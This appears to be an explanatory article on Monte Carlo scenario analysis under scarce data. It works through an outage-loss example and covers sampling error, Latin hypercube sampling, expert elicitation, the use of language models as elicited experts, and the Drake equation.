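# Monte Carlo scenario analysis for decisions when data are scarce

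## How does a Monte Carlo scenario analysis work?

Monte Carlo scenario analysis estimates the possible results of a decision when the quantities behind it are uncertain. The analyst writes a formula or computer program that calculates a result from those quantities, then assigns each uncertain quantity a range of possible values and their probabilities. A computer picks values at random according to those probabilities and calculates the result, repeating this thousands of times. This produces a range of results instead of a single forecast. The analyst can use these to estimate how large a loss might be, or how often a project would fail to pay for itself. A scenario is a described set of conditions under which the calculation runs, such as a recession or a change in the law. Physicists, engineers, investors and environmental regulators use the method. Because its inputs can be guesses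 as well as measurements, people often use it when they have few data, which is also when its results are hardest to check.

The technique originated at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory just after the Second World War. In 1946 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was playing solitaire while recovering from an illness, and he wanted to know the chance of winning a game. By his own account, printed in Eckhardt (1987), he spent a long time on the combinatorics before wondering whether it would be more practical to lay out a hundred games and count the wins. He saw that the new electronic computers could treat the movement of neutrons the same way. In March 1947 his colleague John von Neumann wrote out a scheme for following one neutron from collision to collision, using random numbers to determine whether it bounced off a nucleus, was absorbed or split the nucleus. Von Neumann estimated that the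 ENIAC, the first electronic computer, would take about five hours to follow 100 neutrons through 100 collisions each. The physicist Nicholas Metropolis suggested the name. In *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method*, Metropolis (1987) connected it to an uncle of Ulam's who borrowed money from relatives because he "just had to go to Monte Carlo."

David Hertz, a management consultant, introduced the idea to business in a 1964 *Harvard Business Review* article, which the magazine reprinted as Hertz (1979), *Risk Analysis in Capital Investment*. Hertz wanted managers choosing between investments to see the probability of each possible rate of return. Most of what follows is his method.

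### An example: the backup system

An organisation can pay $2.5 million for a backup system that would avert all its losses from outages over the next five years. Whether that is a good price depends on what the outages would otherwise cost, which nobody knows. A model is a rule that links the things nobody knows to the thing the organisation wants to find out. Here it fits on one line:

loss = number of outages × hours per outage × cost per hour

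Every such model has the form Y = f(X) in the notation of JCGM (2008), an international guide to the Monte Carlo method for measurement laboratories. X stands for all the inputs together and Y for the output. The function f can be a single multiplication, as here, or a program that runs for hours.

The organisation's best guesses are 4 outages, 10 hours each and $50,000 an hour. It is 90% sure that the number of outages will be within a factor of 2 of its guess, so between 2 and 8. For the hours the factor is 3 (3.3 to 30 hours), and for the hourly cost it is 1.5 ($33,000 to $75,000).

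An input distribution assigns probabilities to all the possible values of one uncertain input. A percentile is a point on that distribution. For example, the 95th percentile of the number of outages is 8, which means that the organisation gives a 95% probability to 8 or fewer. The 50th percentile is the median, and each of the best guesses here is a median. All three distributions in the example are lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. A lognormal quantity cannot fall below zero, is as likely to exceed twice its median as to fall below half of it, and has a long tail of high values. The choice of that shape depends on evidence and needs separate treatment. The computer draws the three inputs independently, so a run with many outages is no more likely than any other to have long ones, although real outages may well not behave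 like that.

The example also simplifies the number of outages by drawing it from a lognormal distribution, which can produce values like 3.2 even though outages come in whole numbers. In a real analysis, an analyst would probably use a distribution for counts. But with three lognormals, we can calculate the exact answer by hand and compare it with the simulated one.

### Variability and lack of knowledge

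"Hours per outage" can mean the length of a single outage or the average length of all outages. One outage may last three hours and the next twenty, and this variability would remain however carefully the organisation kept records. Uncertainty about the average comes from lack of knowledge, because the organisation has seen few outages, and more records would narrow the range.

In the example, the range of 3.3 to 30 hours describes the average length of an outage, so each pass through the model draws one value and applies it to every outage in that pass. If the range described individual outages, the computer should draw a separate length for each and add them up. The total would then vary less, because long and short outages partly cancel. With exactly four outages, the total averages 50 hours either way, but its standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is about 37 hours with one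 shared draw and only about 19 with separate draws. An analyst who mistakenly enters a range for single outages as a range for the average therefore doubles the spread of total downtime, and the opposite mistake halves it.

In *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis*, the US Environmental Protection Agency asks its risk assessors to characterise both variability and uncertainty. Measurement scientists mostly deal with lack of knowledge about a single fixed quantity, so JCGM treats an input distribution as a degree of belief, "not to be understood as a frequency density." Variability and lack of knowledge can take the same mathematical form, and a computer will sample either, so the analyst has to keep track of which one each distribution represents.

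### The steps

A run is one pass through the model with one randomly drawn value for every uncertain input. The whole procedure goes like this:

1. Decide which inputs are uncertain and give each one a distribution.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Put the values into the model and record the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the results from lowest to highest and read off percentiles. With 10,000 runs, the 500th result from the bottom is the 5th percentile and the 9,500th is the 95th.

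The outcome range, which measurement guides call a coverage interval, is the interval between two percentiles of the simulated results. The simulated probability of exceeding a threshold is the share of results above it.

The basic steps have barely changed in sixty years. Timonen, Kozlova and colleagues (2026), in *Decision support framework for mitigating failure demand in healthcare*, followed them to evaluate two ways of cutting needless phone calls to Finnish health centres. They also saved the inputs of every run along with its result, which takes little extra effort and lets analysts check afterwards which inputs drove the results.

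Computers are good at producing uniform random numbers, which are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but step 2 needs values that follow a particular lopsided distribution. The conversion uses the cumulative distribution function, written G(x), which gives the probability that the quantity is x or less. The computer draws a uniform random number u and finds the x for which G(x) = u. If u is 0.80, then x is the 80th percentile of the input. Since u falls between 0.40 and 0.50 one time in ten, x falls between the 40th and 50th percentiles one time in ten, as it should under that distribution.

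For a lognormal input the backwards step has a simple form:

x = median × exp(σz)

Here z is the point on the standard bell curve with a share u of the area to its left, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Ninety per cent of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so a 90% range from one-third of the median to three times the median gives σ = ln 3 / 1.645 = 0.668 for the hours. The same calculation gives 0.421 for the number of outages and 0.247 for the hourly cost. If u = 0.80 for the hours, z = 0.842 and the draw is 10 × exp(0.668 × 0.842), or 17.5 hours.

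Ulam had proposed this inverse method by 1947, according to Eckhardt. For cases where the inverse is awkward to compute, von Neumann suggested scattering random points over a box that contains the distribution's curve and keeping only those that land under the curve.

Here are five runs of the outage model, with uniform numbers picked for illustration.

| Run | Uniform numbers | Outages | Hours each | Cost per hour | Loss |
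|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30, 0.80, 0.55 | 3.21 | 17.54 | $51,570 | $2.90 million |
| 2 | 0.62, 0.15, 0.40 | 4.55 | 5.00 | $46,970 | $1.07 million |
| 3 | 0.91, 0.88, 0.70 | 7.04 | 21.92 | $56,900 | $8.78 million |
| 4 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.75 | 3.79 | 7.73 | $59,040 | $1.73 million |
| 5 | 0.08, 0.52, 0.33 | 2.21 | 10.34 | $44,860 | $1.03 million |

In order, the losses are $1.03, $1.07, $1.73, $2.90 and $8.78 million. The median is $1.73 million, but the average is $3.10 million because run 3 accounts for more than half of the total. Two of the five losses exceed the price of the backup system. Five runs are too few to draw conclusions from, but the losses are already visibly lopsided.

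How close would a proper simulation come? In this case there is an exact answer to compare it with. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and independent bell curves add up to another bell curve whose variance (the standard deviation squared) is the sum of theirs. So the loss is lognormal too, with

σ = √(0.421² + 0.668² + 0.247²) = 0.827

and everything else follows. The median loss is $2.0 million. The 5th and 95th percentiles lie a factor of exp(1.645 × 0.827), or 3.9, either side of it, which makes the 90% outcome range $0.51 million to $7.8 million. The mean is $2.82 million. The probability that the loss exceeds $2.5 million is 39%. A simulation with enough runs converges on these figures. For most models worth simulating no such shortcut exists, and the sorted list of runs is all that the analyst has.

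People used to calculate a best case and a worst case instead, and often still do. With all three inputs at the bottom of their 90% ranges, the loss is $0.22 million, and with all three at the top, it is $18 million. That range is far too wide to help. All three inputs pass their 95th percentiles together in only one run in 8,000, and the chance that the loss exceeds $18 million through any combination is about 0.4%. When the forester Robert Engelhard and the economist Walter Anderson brought Hertz's method to the US Forest Service in *A Method of Assessing Risk in Forestry Investments* (1983), they likewise criticized pessimistic and optimistic estimates for giving a range without showing which part of it is likely.

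### Why the best guess misleads

With the three best guesses as inputs, the modelled loss is 4 × 10 × $50,000 = $2.0 million. The backup system costs $2.5 million, so an organisation that relied only on this estimate would not buy it.

But the expected loss, meaning the average over all the possibilities weighted by their probabilities, is $2.82 million, so the system is worth buying, with an average gain of about $0.32 million. The best-guess calculation uses the same beliefs about outages but leaves out this average, and the two results disagree because the losses are lopsided. In 61% of runs the loss stays below the price and averages $1.34 million, so a buyer would have overspent by an average of $1.16 million. In the other 39% it averages $5.09 million, and a buyer would have saved an average of $2.59 million. The savings are less frequent but more than twice as large. Weighted by probability,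 they come to about $1.0 million (0.39 × 2.59), against about $0.7 million of overspending (0.61 × 1.16). Whether an organisation that will face this choice only once should go by the average is a separate question.

This partly depends on which number people give when asked for a best guess. The 10 hours is a median, and the mean of the same distribution is 12.5 hours because very long outages pull it up. The means of the other two inputs are 4.37 outages and about $51,500 an hour. Multiplying the three means gives $2.82 million, which is exactly the expected loss. So in this example, an analyst who had asked for means would not have needed the simulation to find the expected loss.

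That works only because the model is a plain product of independent inputs. If the organisation instead lost money only for the hours by which the average outage ran past 15, the loss would be zero at both the median of 10 hours and the mean of 12.5 hours. Yet 27% of runs draw a value above 15, and the excess averages about 2.5 hours per outage over all the runs, so no typical value of the input gives the right answer. The general rule is called Jensen's inequality. Where a model's output curves upward as an input rises, the average output is higher than the output at the average input, and where it curves downward, the average output is lower. The two are sure to agree only when the relationship is a straight line.

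The error can therefore go either way, and in forestry it made an investment look better than it was. Engelhard and Anderson asked experienced forest managers for the probabilities of various costs of a slash pine plantation harvested after thirty years. One random draw gave costs worth $131.39 an acre at the start and an income of $787.20 at harvest, which is an annual return of (787.20 / 131.39)^(1/30) − 1, or about 6.1%. The computer repeated this 10,000 times. A conventional analysis with the "most likely" figures predicted a return of 5.1%, but only 42.7% of the runs reached that, and the median return was 4.9%. Part of the reason is probably that a most-likely forecast leaves out unlikely events, nearly all of which lower the return. In the simulation, 28% of plantations needed replanting, and 5% were lost altogether before they earned anything.

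Engelhard and Anderson also gave a quicker argument against using single figures. If six inputs each have a 60% chance of turning out as forecast, the chance that all six do is 0.6⁶, or less than 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument slightly overstates the case, because errors in opposite directions cancel and a forecast can be close to the truth even when several of its inputs are wrong.

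### How many runs are enough

Two analysts with the same model and the same distributions, but different random numbers, will get slightly different answers. This is sampling error, and its size is easy to derive. Take the 39%. Each run either exceeds $2.5 million or does not, so score it 1 or 0. If p is the true probability, the score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The simulated probability is the average of n independent scores, and averaging divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical size of the miss, is the square root of that:

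√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.39 × 0.61 / 10,000) ≈ 0.005

The standard error is half a percentage point with 10,000 runs and about 1.5 points with 1,000. About 95% of simulations land within two standard errors of the exact figure. With the five runs in the table, the standard error is 22 points, so it was luck that the share above the price, two in five, came so close to 39%. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, halving it takes four times as many runs. Cutting it to a tenth of a point would take about 240,000.

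The error of a simulated mean follows the same rule, with the standard deviation of the results in place of √(p(1 − p)). For the outage loss that standard deviation is $2.8 million, so 10,000 runs give the expected loss to within about $28,000. A hundred runs give it to within about $280,000, nearly as large as the $320,000 by which the expected loss exceeds the $2.5 million price. About one in eight 100-run simulations would put the average below that price and reverse the advice.

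Percentiles far out in the tail need the most runs to estimate precisely, because so few results land there. In 10,000 runs, only ten results lie above the 99.9th percentile, which bank regulation often requires, according to Vose Software's *How many Monte Carlo samples are enough?*. For the outage loss, that percentile is about $26 million, with a standard error of about $2 million, while the median's standard error from the same runs is $0.02 million. Vose, which makes simulation software, also suggests, as a rule of thumb, 200 to 400 runs before a cumulative curve stops changing visibly and 1,000 to 2,000 for a histogram. These limits matter little for a one-line model, because 10,000 runs take only moments and the analyst can easily run more.

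Other models take hours for each run, so it is worth choosing the draws carefully. Plain random numbers can clump and leave parts of a distribution unsampled. None of the five runs in the table drew an hourly cost from the lowest or highest fifth of its distribution. Latin hypercube sampling prevents such gaps. To make n runs, the analyst cuts each input's distribution into n slices of equal probability, draws one value from every slice, and shuffles each input's values separately before combining them into runs. With five runs, every input then has one value from each fifth of its distribution. The lhs package for the statistical language R does this with uniform numbers, which the user then converts into the distributions the model needs by the same backwards step as before.

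Latin hypercube sampling comes from *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables*, a 1979 paper reprinted as McKay, Beckman and Conover (2000). They proved that if the output only ever rises, or only ever falls, as each input increases, a Latin hypercube estimate of the mean or of a cumulative probability has a variance no larger than that of plain random sampling. The outage model meets that condition. They also tried the method on a program that simulated water escaping from a burst pipe, part of a reactor safety study, with four uncertain inputs and only 16 runs at a time. Over 50 repetitions, the standard deviation of the estimated mean pressure was roughly a quarter of what plain sampling gave. By the square-root rule, plain sampling would have needed about sixteen times as many runs to match that.

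How much Latin hypercube sampling helps depends on the model, because it removes nearly all of the error that comes from the inputs acting separately but little of the error that comes from their interactions. In the outage example, the inputs' separate effects account for about 83% of the variance of the loss, so the standard error of the expected loss at 10,000 runs would fall from $28,000 to about $11,000. A small drawback is that the runs are no longer independent, so the formula for the standard error no longer applies. The analyst has to repeat the whole exercise with fresh shuffles and measure how much the answers vary, as McKay and colleagues did.

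The standard error measures only the error from using a limited number of runs, which is usually the least important source of error. Suppose the analysis assumes a median outage of 10 hours but the true median is 8, an easy mistake to make with only a handful of records. With the correct median, the expected loss falls to $2.25 million, and on average the backup system no longer pays for itself. The chance that the loss exceeds the system's price falls from 39% to 29%, a shift twenty times the standard error at 10,000 runs. A million runs would cut the standard error to a twentieth of a percentage point but leave the ten-point mistake unchanged, because extra runs draw from the same assumptions and add no evidence about outages.

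Engelhard and Anderson acknowledged that their timber prices for a harvest decades away were someone's best judgement, because a future market cannot be sampled. The resulting curve of returns was therefore also a judgement and could not have a confidence band. EPA accepts Monte Carlo analysis only "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions."

The Finnish health centres show how much can depend on that condition. Timonen and colleagues found that one proposal, writing clearer instructions so that fewer patients would ring back, made money in every run, and they strongly recommended it on economic grounds. One of the three most important inputs was the share of repeat calls that better instructions would remove. It ranged from 21% to 39%, based on an estimate of 30% plus or minus three-tenths of that figure. The simulation covered this range thoroughly but included no runs in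 which the instructions removed a smaller share of the calls, such as 5%.

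## Where do the input distributions come from when there are almost no data?

The outage example gave no basis for its ranges except that the organisation felt 90% sure of them. Someone who has to defend such a range to a finance director can usually support it with a few records, other people's records, or the opinion of somebody who has dealt with outages before. The less evidence there is, the more the result depends on the analyst's unsupported choices.

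### A handful of past cases

Suppose the organisation has logged five outages and wants a 90% range for the length of the sixth. Outage lengths are skewed but their logarithms are roughly symmetrical, so it calculates the average ȳ and standard deviation s of the five logarithms. Using the range ȳ ± 1.645s, with the bell-curve multiplier from the example, would treat ȳ and s as the true mean and spread, when they are only rough estimates based on five records.

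If σ is the true spread, the next logarithm y varies around the true mean with variance σ², and the average of n records misses that mean with variance σ²/n. So the gap between y and ȳ has variance σ²(1 + 1/n). The analyst also has to use s in place of σ, and in small samples s often comes out too low. Allowing for both, the ratio

(y − ȳ) / (s√(1 + 1/n))

follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve with fatter tails. ("Student" was W. S. Gosset, who worked with small samples at the Guinness brewery.) For five records the 95th percentile of t is 2.132, and the multiplier on s is 2.132 × √1.2 = 2.34. If s happens to equal the example's 0.668, the range widens from a factor of 3 either side of the median to a factor of exp(2.34 × 0.668), or about 4.8. Around a median of 10 hours, that is 2.1 to 48 hours. The uncorrected range would contain the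 next outage only 79% of the time.

| Past records | Multiplier on s | Factor either side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.73 | 175 |
| 3 | 3.37 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 2.34 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 1.73 | 3.2 |
| Unlimited | 1.645 | 3.0 |

Two records are nearly worthless for estimating an input distribution, but with ten, most of the disadvantage of a small sample is gone. Vose Software's *Modeling expert opinion* warns that people tend to overestimate how much they can learn from a small data set, and recommends a statistical calculation over an expert's interpretation of the same few numbers.

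The hours input in the outage model is an average over all the outages in a run, so the records behind it should be averages too. The calculation applies unchanged if the five records are, for example, the average outage lengths at five similar organisations. Five single outages from one organisation's log can also give a range for the median outage length at that organisation. In that case the 1 under the square root drops out, the multiplier falls to 0.95, and the factor falls to 1.9.

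When the simulation uses the wider range, the hours follow a "log-t" distribution, which has no finite mean. The tails of a t distribution shrink as a power of the distance from the centre, but converting logarithms back into hours requires an exponential, which grows faster than any power. Ten thousand runs will still produce an average, but it depends heavily on the few most extreme draws, and another ten thousand may give a very different one.

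The analyst has to cut the tail somewhere. If the computer redraws any value above 100 hours, the expected loss is about $3.1 million. With the cut at 720 hours (thirty days) it is $3.8 million, and with the cut at a year it is $4.6 million. The median loss is about $2.0 million wherever the cut falls. The analyst can't tell from five records which cut is right, but an engineer might know something relevant, for example that the organisation would rent replacement equipment after a week.

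### Events that have never happened

A record with no events can still be used to set an upper limit on their probability. Suppose a site has run for 20 years without a fire. If the chance of a fire is p in every year, the chance of 20 years without one is (1 − p)^20, which equals 5% when p is 13.9% and is smaller for any higher p. The 95% upper limit on p is therefore 13.9%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, this limit is about 3/n after n trials with no events, an approximation called the rule of three. Here it gives 15%.

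An upper limit alone is a poor input. A yearly chance of 13.9% means a better than even chance of a fire within five years, which few people would believe of an ordinary building. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule gives a central estimate instead. It assumes that before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s events in n trials, the chance of an event in the next trial is then (s + 1)/(n + 2). For the site, that is 1/22, or 4.5%, and the chance of at least one fire in the next five years is 19%.

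With so little evidence, the starting distribution matters a great deal. If it treats every value of p as equally likely, it gives only a one in a thousand chance that p is below one in a thousand, which is implausible for fires. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) makes the same criticism of estimates of how often life arises on planets. It calls a uniform starting distribution overconfident and favors one that is also uncertain about the order of magnitude.

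### Borrowing from similar cases

A hundred similar sites with 20 years of records each make 2,000 site-years. If they had four fires between them, Laplace's rule gives 5/2,002, or 0.25% a year, about one-eighteenth of the figure from the single clean record. Records like these can improve the estimate more than any formula can, provided the sites are similar. Deciding whether they are similar is also a judgement, because old wiring or a wooden roof could make one site several times as risky as the average.

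Banks have had to estimate extreme losses from very few records. The international Basel II rules required a bank that used its own model to hold enough capital to cover its total yearly losses from fraud, failed systems and other operational trouble in all but one year in a thousand. Yet most banks have only five to ten years of reliable loss records, as de Jongh, Raubenheimer and Gericke point out in *Construction of Forward-Looking Distributions Using Limited Historical Data and Scenario Assessments*. In a very bad year, one huge loss usually makes up most of the total, so the one-in-a-thousand-year total is close to the one-in-a-thousand-year single loss. At a bank with 50 losses a year, only one loss in 50,000 is larger than that single loss, and seven years of records would contain only about 350 losses.

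Banks supplement their own loss records with records from other banks, rescaled for differences in size, and with expert estimates. One bank asked experts what size of loss it would exceed only once in 7 years, once in 20 and once in 100. It chose 7 because it had seven years of reliable records, so the experts could start from the largest recorded loss and go higher if they expected conditions to get worse, or lower if they expected improvement.

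These questions are hard because they concern a tiny fraction of losses. With 50 losses a year, the 1-in-7-year question is about the largest 0.3% of losses and the 1-in-100-year question about the largest 0.02%. De Jongh and colleagues suggest that experts consider only losses above the level the bank exceeds about once a year. A twentieth of those losses exceed the 1-in-20-year loss, so the experts don't have to think about how many small losses there are. De Jongh and colleagues still doubt that experts can realistically judge events much rarer than once in 30 years, so the thousand-year figure is an extrapolation along whatever curve the modeller has fitted. Basel III stops banks from using such models to set their minimum regulatory capital, though they can still use them for internal decisions.

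### Asking experts

Elicitation means getting probabilities out of people in an orderly way. Methods differ, but a typical session for the hours input would go like this:

1. Split the quantity into parts that the expert can picture, such as the time to notice an outage, find the fault and repair it.
2. Give all the experts the same evidence and let them discuss it, without mentioning numbers.
3. Ask each expert in private for percentiles. "What length is the average outage only 5% likely to exceed?" gives the 95th. The 5th and the median come afterwards.
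4. Fit a curve to the answers, show it to the expert, and change it if it looks wrong to them.
5. Combine the experts' curves.

The order of the questions in step 3 matters because people who start with their best guess tend to set the extremes too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Vose Software therefore advises asking for the highest value first, then the lowest, and then the most likely.

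Splitting also helps with probabilities, because an expert who won't estimate the probability of a whole chain of events may be willing to judge each link. *Monte Carlo simulation of scenario probability distributions*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes software for this. The expert gives a distribution for the chance of event A, another for B once A has happened, and another for C once both have. The program draws one value from each distribution and multiplies them to get a probability for the whole chain. It draws the three values independently, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the expert is too pessimistic about all three events.

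Step 5 has caused the most argument. In the Delphi method, devised by researchers at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s, experts answer anonymous questionnaires over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. In the Sheffield method, or SHELF, experts first write down their own limits, medians and quartiles. A facilitator displays the resulting curves together, and the experts discuss the differences. They then agree on the distribution that an impartial observer would hold after listening to them. A confident speaker can sway this discussion, a problem that Delphi's anonymity is meant to prevent.

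In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, the analyst tests each expert with seed questions, asked along with the target questions. The seed questions cover closely related matters, and the analyst knows the answers but the experts do not (Lyly, 2020, *Eliciting Expert Judgements for Probabilistic Cross-Impact Assessment*). For outages, a seed question might be how long outages lasted on average at another company last year. The analyst then weights the experts by how well they answered the seed questions.

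The weights work as follows. An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles cut the possible answers to each question into four bins. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, the true answers will fall into those bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time in the long run. Call these ideal shares pᵢ and the observed shares sᵢ. Over N questions, the mismatch is

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and the calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by bad luck. Take ten seed questions. An expert whose bins hold 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers scores 0.83. One whose bins hold 3, 2, 2 and 3, so that the 90% ranges missed six times in ten, scores 0.002. Cooke multiplies this by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff. Even if the second expert's ranges earned twice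 the information score, the first would carry over 200 times the weight.

Lyly tried a combination of Delphi and Cooke's scoring on five experts. Their judgements of single probabilities came out as reliable. Their judgements of how much one event would change the chance of another contradicted each other until an algorithm adjusted them, and were poorly calibrated.

Most people give ranges that are too narrow. In a study published in 1982, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained quantities such as annual US egg production. About 20 of the 1,000 ranges should have missed the true value, but 426 did. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been, and that how people were asked made a large difference.

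Milder overconfidence also matters. Suppose past tests show that an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth 74% of the time, with the misses split evenly between too high and too low. If that expert gives a factor of 3 for the hours, the analyst should widen it to about 5.

### Language models as experts

Panels of experts are slow and expensive, and some analysts have started to ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, for the same numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), many of them at the AI-risk organisation SaferAI, did this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine simulations of cybercrime. Like the outage loss, the result of each simulation is a product, here of the number of attackers, the yearly attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success.

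For one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small companies, the analysts also ran a human panel. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each input, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They did this for several levels of AI ability, defined by the hardest hacking task the AI could solve, and answered again after an online discussion. The analysts fitted distributions to the answers. Each run drew all its inputs from the distributions of one randomly chosen expert, so that a pessimist's estimates were not mixed with an optimist's.

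An expert who disagrees with everyone else has some reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of their range, and found that it varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert estimated that an input would be a third of its starting value once attackers had AI, apparently because they had overlooked the starting value.

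The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated five experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these gaps, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the real ones did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because all five were the same model.

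Simulated losses fell in two of the nine scenarios when attackers gained AI, partly because Claude had replaced some wide, lopsided ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones with lower means. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

AI systems have since become much better at forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares professional forecasters with bots on questions that resolve within months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In the summer 2026 round, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That is effectively a tie (p = 0.935), whereas the gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals outscored every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did far worse than the team of the best ten, so it matters which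 bots are combined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, using a different test.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to inputs like hours per outage, because there are years of published figures on Tesla but there may be none on an organisation's own server room. Language models can answer hundreds of seed questions cheaply, though, so an analyst can measure their calibration on similar quantities before relying on them. The seed answers have to be unpublished or newer than the model's training data, because a model that has seen the answers could recall them.

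### Choosing a shape

Often the expert gives only a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. Suppose that for the hours these are 3, 8 and 40. Plenty of distributions fit, and simulation software usually offers three:

- The uniform distribution ignores the most likely value and treats everything from 3 to 40 as equally probable. Its mean is (3 + 40)/2, or 21.5 hours.
- The triangular distribution rises in a straight line from the minimum to the most likely value and falls in a straight line to the maximum. Its mean is (3 + 8 + 40)/3, or 17 hours.
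- The PERT distribution is a smooth hump that counts the most likely value four times. Its mean is (3 + 4 × 8 + 40)/6, or 12.5 hours.

With the other inputs as before, the same expert estimates give an expected loss of $4.8 million with the uniform distribution, $3.8 million with the triangle and $2.8 million with PERT. Vose Software prefers a version of PERT because its shape usually matches what the expert has in mind better than a triangle does, which is a good reason to show the expert the curve.

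The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a general rule, maximum entropy, under which the analyst picks the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what is known, to add as little extra information as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities pᵢ of equal slices of a range, it is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Four equally likely slices have an entropy of 1.39, while slices with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94. An analyst who knows only a minimum and a maximum would use the uniform distribution. One who knows only a mean and a standard deviation would use the normal distribution, or the lognormal if they are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm.

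The triangular and PERT distributions are conventions that tend to look reasonable, but the maximum entropy principle does not justify either. Every value in a flat distribution's range is equally likely, so 8 hours is already a most likely value, and learning that it is the peak does not change the maximum entropy answer.

A weakness of the uniform distribution is that it depends on the choice of scale, since a distribution that is flat in hours is not flat in the logarithm of hours. A log-uniform distribution from 3 to 40 hours gives every doubling within that range the same probability. Its mean is 14.3 hours, compared with 21.5 for the uniform distribution, and maximum entropy alone does not determine which scale to use. Critics object that choosing any single shape assumes more than the expert knows, and some analysts instead use probability bounds, which are upper and lower limits on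 the distribution.

The width of a distribution matters as much as its shape. Every distribution in the table below is lognormal with a median of 10 hours, and only the width varies. The width is set by a factor, and the 90% range runs from the median divided by that factor to the median multiplied by it.

| Factor for the hours | Expected loss | 95th percentile | Chance of exceeding $2.5 million |
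|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.5 million | $5.8 million | 36% |
| 3 | $2.8 million | $7.8 million | 39% |
| 5 | $3.6 million | $12 million | 42% |
| 10 | $6.0 million | $23 million | 44% |

Widening the factor from 3 to 5, to correct for the mildly overconfident expert, raises the expected loss to $3.6 million and the 95th percentile to $12 million. With a factor of 2, the expected loss is $2.46 million, just under the price of the backup system, so on average the purchase no longer pays for itself. The median loss is $2.0 million in every row, yet the system looks better the less the organisation knows about its outages. The chance of a loss above the price barely changes, because widening a range around a fixed median mostly makes the bad cases worse without making them much more common. An analyst with little idea of the right width can trust that chance more than the expected loss.

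### The Fermi paradox

The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy by multiplying seven factors. People who use a single guess for each factor have mostly got a large number, which makes it seem paradoxical that we have detected none. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, instead uses distributions for the factors and runs a Monte Carlo simulation.

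Lumina, a company that makes modelling software, retells their simplified example, in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation. If each factor is 0.1, the expected number of civilisations among 100 billion stars is about 100, and the chance of an empty galaxy is negligible (about e^−100). If each factor can instead fall anywhere between 0 and 0.2 with equal probability, the expected number is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to 21%, because in many runs several factors are low at once.

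The full model used these ranges, which Baak and Snoek (2026) set out in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*.

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| New stars per year in the Galaxy | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction of habitable planets where life starts | Almost 0 to almost 1 |
| Fraction of those where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
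| Fraction of those that send detectable signals | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which they send them | 100 to 10 billion |

All the inputs have log-uniform distributions except the fraction of habitable planets where life starts. That fraction is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the expected number of times life would start on a habitable planet. For x, Sandberg and his co-authors chose a lognormal with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 50 in the natural logarithm. This distribution is so wide that half of the draws fall outside the interval from 2 × 10^−15 to 4 × 10^14. The fraction lands between 1% and 99% in only about 5% of runs. In nearly all the others, life starts on practically every habitable planet or on practically none.

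The average number of civilisations in the Galaxy across the runs was 27 million, but 52% of runs gave fewer than one, and 38% gave fewer than one in the whole observable universe. Sandberg and his co-authors concluded that the lack of any sign of other civilisations should not be surprising.

Others have rebuilt the model and got similar but not identical results. Lumina found a 48% chance that the Galaxy is empty, and Baak and Snoek found 48% for the Galaxy and 26% for the universe. Lumina called the range for the origin of life implausibly large and tried milder assumptions, which still left a 17% or 23% chance of an empty Galaxy.

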